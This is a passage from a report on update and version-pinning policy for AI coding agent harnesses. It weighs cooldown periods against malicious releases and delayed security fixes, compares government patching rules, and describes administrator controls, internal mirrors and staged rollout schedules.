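| 100 security fixes a year | 0.075% | 0.0025% |
| A break-in through an old flaw costs ten times as much | 0.075% | 0.0025% |

Some of these changes are realistic. An attack on the JavaScript packages chalk and debug in September 2025 lasted about two hours, according to GitHub. One malicious release every two years may also be too high an estimate for any single harness, even though attackers have reached users of several harnesses since 2025.

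The 90% figure is also optimistic. It is close to an estimate by the developer William Woodruff, reported in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). Woodruff estimated from ten attacks in 2024 and 2025 that waiting would reduce exposure by 80–90%, but he assumed a seven-day wait. The wider review of 21 incidents found that seven days would have blocked just over half. A three-day wait would not block a release like Amazon Q's, which was public for about six days, and it would give no protection if all malicious releases lasted that long.

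Still, none of the changes in the table is likely to reverse the answer for an average flaw. Even at 0.075%, the lowest figure for the three-day wait, reversing it would require about one in eight exploited flaws to reach this particular user within three days.

The chance of attack can make waiting the worse choice, because it varies much more than the other inputs. Attackers never use most flaws, but they exploit a few heavily and immediately. Suppose one flaw gives attackers a 5% chance per day of getting into this user's machine. Waiting three days then adds a risk of about 14% for a benefit worth 2.25%. One flaw a year with a daily chance of about 7.5% would cancel nearly all of the user's gain from waiting. The chance also depends on the user, since a well-known company is more likely to be among the first targets than a student working alone.

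The choice between three days and seven is much closer, and a careful user could reasonably choose either. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined popular projects that had switched on a waiting period before GitHub made one the default. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. In the example, going from three days to seven adds 40 days of exposure a year. If the longer wait also raised the share of malicious releases avoided from 90% to 95%, it would be worthwhile only while the chance of attack was below about 0.03% per flaw per day.

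### What if everyone waits?

Beattie and colleagues remarked in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because people discover a patch's bugs by using it. One reader of LWN's article added that if most administrators waited, bugs would take longer to appear, and the next study would recommend an even longer wait.

Cal Paterson makes a moral version of this objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, arguing that people who wait rely on others to be hacked first. Woodruff replied that they mostly rely on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly. That answer works less well for regressions, because a malware scanner won't detect that an agent has become more forgetful. Somebody has to use the new version and report the problem.

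Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a while before offering it to the public. Debian already does something similar, holding packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, but it would delay urgent fixes for everyone unless some releases could skip it.

### Letting security fixes skip the wait

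The best wait depends heavily on the flaw, so one compromise is to delay ordinary releases and install security fixes at once, as Dependabot does by default. In the worked example, this would remove all 30 days of added exposure and keep the full reduction of 0.225 compromises a year. But it works only if the vendor separates security fixes from other changes and announces them promptly.

Harness vendors often release fixes together with new features, so a user who wants a fix has to accept the features too, along with any regressions. A vendor can avoid this by backporting the fix, which means adding it to an older version without the other changes. The user's tool then has to exempt that release from the waiting period. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, recommends that such an exemption name one exact version so that the waiting period still covers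 all the others.

Security flaws also tend to be announced after they are fixed. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub and found that in 97.1% of cases the fix was public before the flaw was disclosed, with a median gap of 18 days. For Node.js packages, *X.js* (2026) reports that the median time from the first fixed release to the advisory was 64 days in 2021 but has been between one and five days since 2023. The gap in *PoCEvolve* may be longer than this recent one partly because it is counted from the first change to the source code.

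While a tool waits for an advisory, it does nothing, but attackers can already study the fix. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) describes this as a race between attackers writing exploits and security teams reviewing advisories.

The gap between a fix and its advisory also means that a fast lane for security fixes helps users with long waits much more than those with short ones. If an advisory comes out five days after the fix, someone who waits three days to update already has the fix from an ordinary update. In two of Anthropic's cases, the advisory followed the fix by ten days and by three weeks, so the fast lane would not have helped that person. For someone who has frozen the harness for 90 days, the fast lane could remove more than two months of exposure.

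Many projects that rely on security alerts still update late. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, among projects that use Java packages, those using Dependabot's security updates adopted 63.8% of fixes more than 30 days late and 46.9% more than 90 days late. Projects that had set up ordinary version updates had the shortest median delay. They may be better maintained, but according to the study, ordinary updates also start when a release appears, while security updates wait for the advisory.

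The reactive policy in Di Tizio and colleagues' study depends on this kind of alert, and it did well because the simulated company always acted on schedule. A real team that freezes its harness needs someone who will read each advisory and install the fix. Willison (2025) argues for watching release notes and advisories closely because late security fixes are dangerous. This is sensible, but a team that does so will still miss fixes that vendors leave out of both.

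If the updater trusts the publisher's own label, an attacker with a stolen publishing token can also skip the wait by calling a malicious release an urgent security fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article discussed requiring a CVE number for each exception. One objected that anybody can issue one, and another replied that an attacker might not want to attach such "a big flare" to a malicious release. Checking an outside database, as Dependabot does, is safer than trusting the publisher because the attacker then has to deceive a second organisation.

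Even an imperfect fast lane improves the result in the worked example. Suppose attackers get one malicious release in five through it, and the vendor fails to announce four of its ten security fixes. Waiting then prevents 0.18 compromises a year instead of 0.225, but it adds 12 days of exposure instead of 30. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of attack is below 1.5% per flaw per day, twice the original threshold.

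When a fix for a flaw under attack is only a few hours old, a user may be able to avoid both the attack and the untested fix for a short time. Another reader of LWN's 2002 article described blocking an attack at the network router until other people had tried the patch. A harness user could similarly avoid opening unfamiliar projects, or stop using the agent altogether, until the new version has been public for a few days. This works best when the advisory explains exactly how the attack reaches the user.

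## What do update rules demand, and what do vendors' controls allow?

Many organisations can't choose their waiting period freely, because a government directive, a certificate or a contract sets a deadline for security fixes. Most of these deadlines allow a wait of a few days, but few allow a 90-day freeze. An organisation also needs a harness that lets it enforce its chosen policy, and vendors differ widely in how much control they give administrators.

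### The rules side by side

These rules cover software in general, so applying them to an agent harness takes some interpretation.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Deadline for a fix | Three-day wait | 90-day freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's patching guide, SP 800-40 | Nobody directly | Since 2022 | None | Allowed | Left to the organisation |
| US directive BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Deadlines start on 7 December 2026 | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | Uses up the whole of the shortest deadline | Only for the lowest-risk flaws |
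| UK Cyber Essentials | Organisations that want the certificate | Current version since April 2026 | 14 days for serious or unrated flaws | Allowed | Not allowed once such a fix is 14 days old |
| Australia's Essential Eight | Government bodies; others by choice | Now, with retirement planned | One month for most applications, as little as 48 hours for online services | Too long for the 48-hour cases | Not allowed for government bodies |
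| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Mostly from 11 December 2027 | None for users | Users must be able to postpone updates | Users must be able to turn off automatic updates |

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the most general advice. Its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes patching as preventive maintenance and "a cost of doing business", and recommends that each organisation write its own strategy. The guide therefore supports a planned schedule but does not specify how long it should be. NIST says it has since revised its separate catalogue of security controls to cover how organisations test, deploy and manage updates.

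### The new US directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its directive on known exploited vulnerabilities, BOD 22-01, with BOD 26-04. The old directive gave agencies two weeks to fix any recent flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whatever kind of machine it was on. The new one sets the deadline by asking four questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the machine?
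- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency has three days to fix a flaw that is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, and it must also check whether someone has already broken in. Most other flaws in the catalogue get 14 days. If the answers all point to low risk, the fix can wait for the next major upgrade. In a first test at one large agency, CISA found that 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

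Many harness flaws would probably get a long deadline, because outsiders usually can't reach a developer's laptop directly and, as of June 2026, CISA's catalogue contained no Claude Code flaws. But the deadline can shorten suddenly if CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue, so an agency with a frozen harness needs a way to update it within three days. The system also depends on CVE numbers, so a flaw that a vendor fixes without one, as in the Plugin4Shell case, gets no deadline.

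The directive can affect private companies too. According to Inside Privacy, it binds contractors only if their contracts require compliance, but it directs agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, requires providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

### The UK's 14 days

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate of basic security. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) requires organisations to install an update within 14 days if it fixes a flaw that the vendor calls critical or high risk, or that scores at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The deadline also applies if the vendor doesn't say how serious the flaws fixed by an update are.

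The last condition matters a great deal for harnesses because most of the security fixes that Pik found in Claude Code's release notes had no advisory or severity rating. Read literally, the rule gives an organisation 14 days to install each of them. If a release mixes new features with one serious fix, the organisation must install the whole release by the deadline.

IASME's *Important Update* (2026) says that an organisation now fails the whole assessment if it doesn't install fixes for serious flaws in its applications and their extensions within 14 days. The rule applies to assessment accounts created after 26 April 2026.

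The scheme also requires organisations to enable automatic updates "where possible". A company that turns off its harness's updater might have to justify this to an assessor, even if it installs every fix on time. Claude Code's "stable" channel is a simple way to meet both requirements, because it updates automatically and is usually only about a week behind.

### Australia's rules are changing

ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2025) gives organisations 48 hours to fix a flaw in an online service if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, and two weeks otherwise. A harness on a laptop probably falls under "all other applications". Motadata's *The Essential Eight* lists a one-month deadline for these at the second and third of the model's three levels. Government organisations covered by Australia's protective security policy must reach the second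 level, according to ASD's *Patch applications*. An agent that a company runs as an online service could face the 48-hour deadline.

These deadlines may not last. *Australia replaces Essential Eight with new Essentials* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government is replacing the framework, partly because it no longer reflects how organisations use cloud services. iTnews gives the timetable in its headline, *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*.

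### The EU regulates the vendor

The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, regulates those who put products on the market, whom the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as manufacturers, importers and distributors. A harness that a company sells in the EU would probably count as a product under the Act. Duties to report flaws and incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

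The Act's text, as reproduced by Prighter, calls for automatic security updates by default "where applicable", with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and a way to postpone updates temporarily. So the Act favours automatic updates but protects a customer's right to pin or wait. Sorena notes that automatic updates are not compulsory for every product.

A second requirement, which could help users even more, is that vendors provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Security Updates vs Functionality Updates*. Customers could then install security fixes immediately while delaying new features, which harness vendors rarely make possible today. How much this helps will depend on what "technically feasible" means for a company that releases several versions a week and maintains only the newest.

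### How Claude Code enforces a version range

Anthropic added two settings for administrators in Claude Code version 2.1.163, on 4 June 2026. requiredMinimumVersion sets the oldest version that may start, and requiredMaximumVersion sets the newest. If the installed version is outside that range, Claude Code exits at startup and tells the user to get an approved one. Setting both to the same number allows only that version.

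Anthropic's older minimumVersion setting is much weaker than requiredMinimumVersion because it only limits updates. If an administrator sets minimumVersion to 2.1.300, the updater won't install anything older. This prevents a user who switches from "latest" to "stable" from moving back to a version a week older. But someone who already has 2.1.290 can keep using it. If requiredMinimumVersion is set to 2.1.300, that person can't start the program until they update.

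The new settings have several gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- Versions before 2.1.163 don't support the settings, so a minimum can't stop a very old copy from starting.
- The check happens only at startup. A session that someone leaves open for weeks can keep running a forbidden version.
- Claude Code obeys these settings only if they come from the organisation's managed policy. If a developer puts them in an ordinary settings file, it ignores them without a warning. It also ignores a badly written version number.
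- The desktop app contains its own copy of Claude Code. If the app updates itself past the maximum, local coding sessions stop working. Administrators can turn off the app's updates, but the Microsoft Store still updates copies that came from there.

A company can also lose its version limits by delivering policy in more than one way. Administrators can send policy from Anthropic's web console, through device-management software or in a file on each machine. If more than one of these sources is present, Anthropic explains, Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked one and ignores most of what is in the others. The version limits are not on Anthropic's list of exceptions, so a company could put its limits in a file, later add one unrelated rule in the web console, and lose the limits without any warning. Claude Code's status command shows which source it used, and since version 2.1.242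 administrators can choose to combine the sources.

These settings keep genuine releases within a version range, but they protect only weakly against an attacker. The check is part of the program it restricts, so a malicious release could leave it out. The maximum still helps indirectly, because a genuine copy of Claude Code won't automatically update to a version above it.

### Codex, VS Code and Cursor

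| Product | What an administrator can control | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Channel, automatic updates, oldest and newest version | Plugins, and copies inside other apps |
| Codex CLI | Models, permissions, sandbox and MCP servers; the startup update check | No version range in the policy file |
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot | Whether the editor checks for updates in the background, at startup, on request or never | Extensions, which have separate policies |
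| Cursor | Automatic or manual updates, or none | No built-in delay; extensions update separately |

Vaughan points out that OpenAI's policy file for organisations, requirements.toml, restricts what Codex can do but doesn't fix its version. To do that, a company has to install the chosen version through its device-management software or include it in a container, a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs. A user asked OpenAI for a setting to choose between stable and test releases, but the maintainers closed the request in February 2026 and recommended pinning a version by hand.

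VS Code has a more complete switch for the editor itself. Its strictest setting turns off the built-in updater, including manual checks, so the company has to distribute new versions itself. It doesn't control extensions, or updates that arrive through a Linux package manager or other management software.

Cursor gives administrators less control. According to a thread on Cursor's support forum, a company could not manage the setting for extension updates through its device-management software.

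### When the vendor sets the minimum

A customer can pin a version only as long as the vendor accepts it. According to Microsoft, if an organisation's Copilot policy requires a newer version of VS Code, the AI features can remain unavailable until the organisation installs one. The editor stays at the pinned version, but developers can't use the agent until the update.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also required some users to stop using old versions for security reasons, and a new model may need a newer harness. An organisation that pins its harness version should therefore always have a newer one already tested, because a vendor may give it only days to switch.

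### How an internal mirror works

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved releases. It lets the company decide when a release reaches its developers, even if the harness has no setting for this. A typical mirror works as follows:

1. A script downloads each new release into a holding area that developers can't reach.
2. The script checks the vendor's signature and compares the file's hash with the vendor's published list. If they don't match, it rejects the file and alerts someone.
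3. The release stays in the holding area until the waiting period ends.
4. When someone approves the release, the script copies that same file to the approved area and records its hash and the approver's name.
5. Developers' machines install the harness only from the approved area, and check the hash again.

The company also has to turn off the harness's own updater, which would otherwise download updates directly from the vendor. Extensions and plugins need to go through the mirror too, or they will keep coming from their usual sources.

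A company mirror would have helped against the attack on Cursor's marketplace by giving each new computer the file the company had already checked. But an attacker who takes over the mirror can reach every developer in the company, so the mirror itself needs strong protection.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company gives the approved release to a small group first. For VS Code, Microsoft recommends that administrators install the build and its update policy for a test group, confirm that the policy works, and try ordinary development tasks before expanding the rollout. With Claude Code, administrators can give the test group its own policy with a higher maximum version.

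A larger trial group is more likely to include someone affected by a given fault. If a fault affects one developer in ten, a group of ten has about a 65% chance of including someone it affects, and a group of 30 has about a 96% chance. The group should also include people on Windows, Mac and Linux, because many faults affect only one of them.

### One release, from publication to general use

The schedule below is only an illustration, for a hypothetical company with 300 developers and a trial group of 30. Harness releases come out too often for the company to test each one, so it picks one a week.

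| Stage | Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Within an hour of release | The mirror downloads the release and checks its signature and hash | The script, which rejects any mismatch |
| Selection | Monday, 9 a.m. | The company picks the newest release that has been public for at least three days | The engineer responsible for the harness |
| Checking | Rest of Monday | Someone reads the release notes and runs the tests of permission rules and sample tasks | A security engineer |
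| Trial | Tuesday and Wednesday | The trial group uses the release for normal work | The engineer responsible for the harness |
| General use | Thursday morning | The mirror offers the release to everyone, and the maximum version goes up | The head of developer tools |
| Enforcement | Thursday evening | The minimum version goes up, so older copies no longer start | The head of developer tools |

A fix released just before 9 a.m. on a Friday reaches everyone the following Thursday, six days later. One released just after 9 a.m. is slightly too new on Monday, so it waits for the next round and arrives after 13 days. That meets the UK's 14-day deadline by only one day, and a public holiday or a failed trial would make the company miss it. A company that needs the certificate should probably choose releases twice a week or shorten the trial.

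The cooldown accounts for only three of those days. Most of the rest come from the weekly schedule and the trial, so a company that wants fixes sooner can often get them by deciding on updates more frequently, without giving up its protection against malicious releases.

### A faster route for urgent fixes

The same company needs a separate procedure for a flaw that attackers are using or are likely to use soon:

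| Time after the alert | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company works out whether the flaw affects it and, if necessary, tells developers to stop the risky use | The security engineer on call |
| 2 hours | A second person checks the signature and hash, and confirms from an outside source that the fix is genuine | Another security engineer |
| 4 hours | The permission tests finish, and a few volunteers try the new version | The engineer responsible for the harness |
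| 8 hours | Everyone receives the fix, and the minimum version goes up | The head of developer tools |

The second person guards against a malicious release labelled as an urgent fix, and can check for an entry in CISA's catalogue or GitHub's database of flaws. Developers also have to restart the harness, because raising the minimum version doesn't end running sessions.

This procedure would meet even Australia's 48-hour deadline. Each decision-maker needs a deputy, though, or the fix may wait until somebody returns from holiday.

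### Settings for four kinds of use

| Use | How updates arrive | Version | Other settings | When to change version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Automatically from "stable", or from the mirror | A range of approved versions | Company policy from the server | Weekly |
| Unattended build server | Only when someone rebuilds its container | One exact version | Full model ID; policy file in the container | Weekly, during working hours |
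| Research evaluation | Never during a series of runs | One exact version, with its hash | Full model ID, fixed effort level, local policy file | Between series |
| Regulated system | From the mirror, with a record of each approval | A narrow range | No startup without the current policy | On schedule, within the legal deadline |

On a laptop, a person can notice and report problems, so a range of versions is usually enough. Nobody watches a build server, and Vaughan advises never using the "latest" tag there because a release during the day could change the agent's behaviour between two runs. If an administrator raises the minimum version before someone rebuilds the server's container, Claude Code will not start, and every automated job that uses it will fail.

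The case for freezing everything is strongest for research evaluations. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* describes a setting that turns off Claude Code's usage reporting and stops it from fetching feature switches from Anthropic's server. This removes one source of change during the runs, but it may also make some features unavailable, so the results could differ slightly from what ordinary users get.

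Freezing software versions for an evaluation can still break an update rule. Cyber Essentials lets an organisation exclude unsupported software if it blocks all traffic between that software and the internet, but an agent can't work without that traffic if its model runs on a vendor's servers. Researchers can reduce the security risk by running the agent on a separate machine with no private data or valuable passwords, though this doesn't by itself satisfy the rule.

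For a regulated system, an administrator can block Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the current policy from the server. This prevents an agent from working under outdated permissions. But nobody can start the agent if the server is unreachable, which may be unacceptable for urgent work.

### What do organisations do in practice?

Many organisations update much more slowly than these rules require. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, as cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue during 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, about three times the UK's limit. These figures include servers and other equipment that can be hard to update, so harnesses that update themselves probably do better, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures for them.

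An organisation can pass an audit without keeping all its machines up to date. IASME, which runs the UK scheme, found that a small number of organisations had installed missing updates only on the computers the auditor was testing. If the first sample fails, auditors now check a new random sample as well, and an organisation that fails a second time loses its certificate.

Reviewing harness releases takes work. Classmethod counted 51 changes across three Claude Code releases between 3 and 5 June 2026, including several fixes to permission rules. A team that picks one release a week has fewer to test, but someone still has to read the notes for the skipped releases, because the chosen version includes their changes.

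Whether a team can afford this depends on its size. As a rough estimate, suppose there are 100 changes a week and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. Testing and running the trial might bring that to seven hours. At $100 an hour, the work would cost about $36,000 a year for one harness, or about $120 per developer at the company with 300 developers. A team of five would pay more than $7,000 per developer, so it would usually do better to follow the vendor's slower channel, read the security advisories and spend its remaining effort on limiting what the agent can reach.
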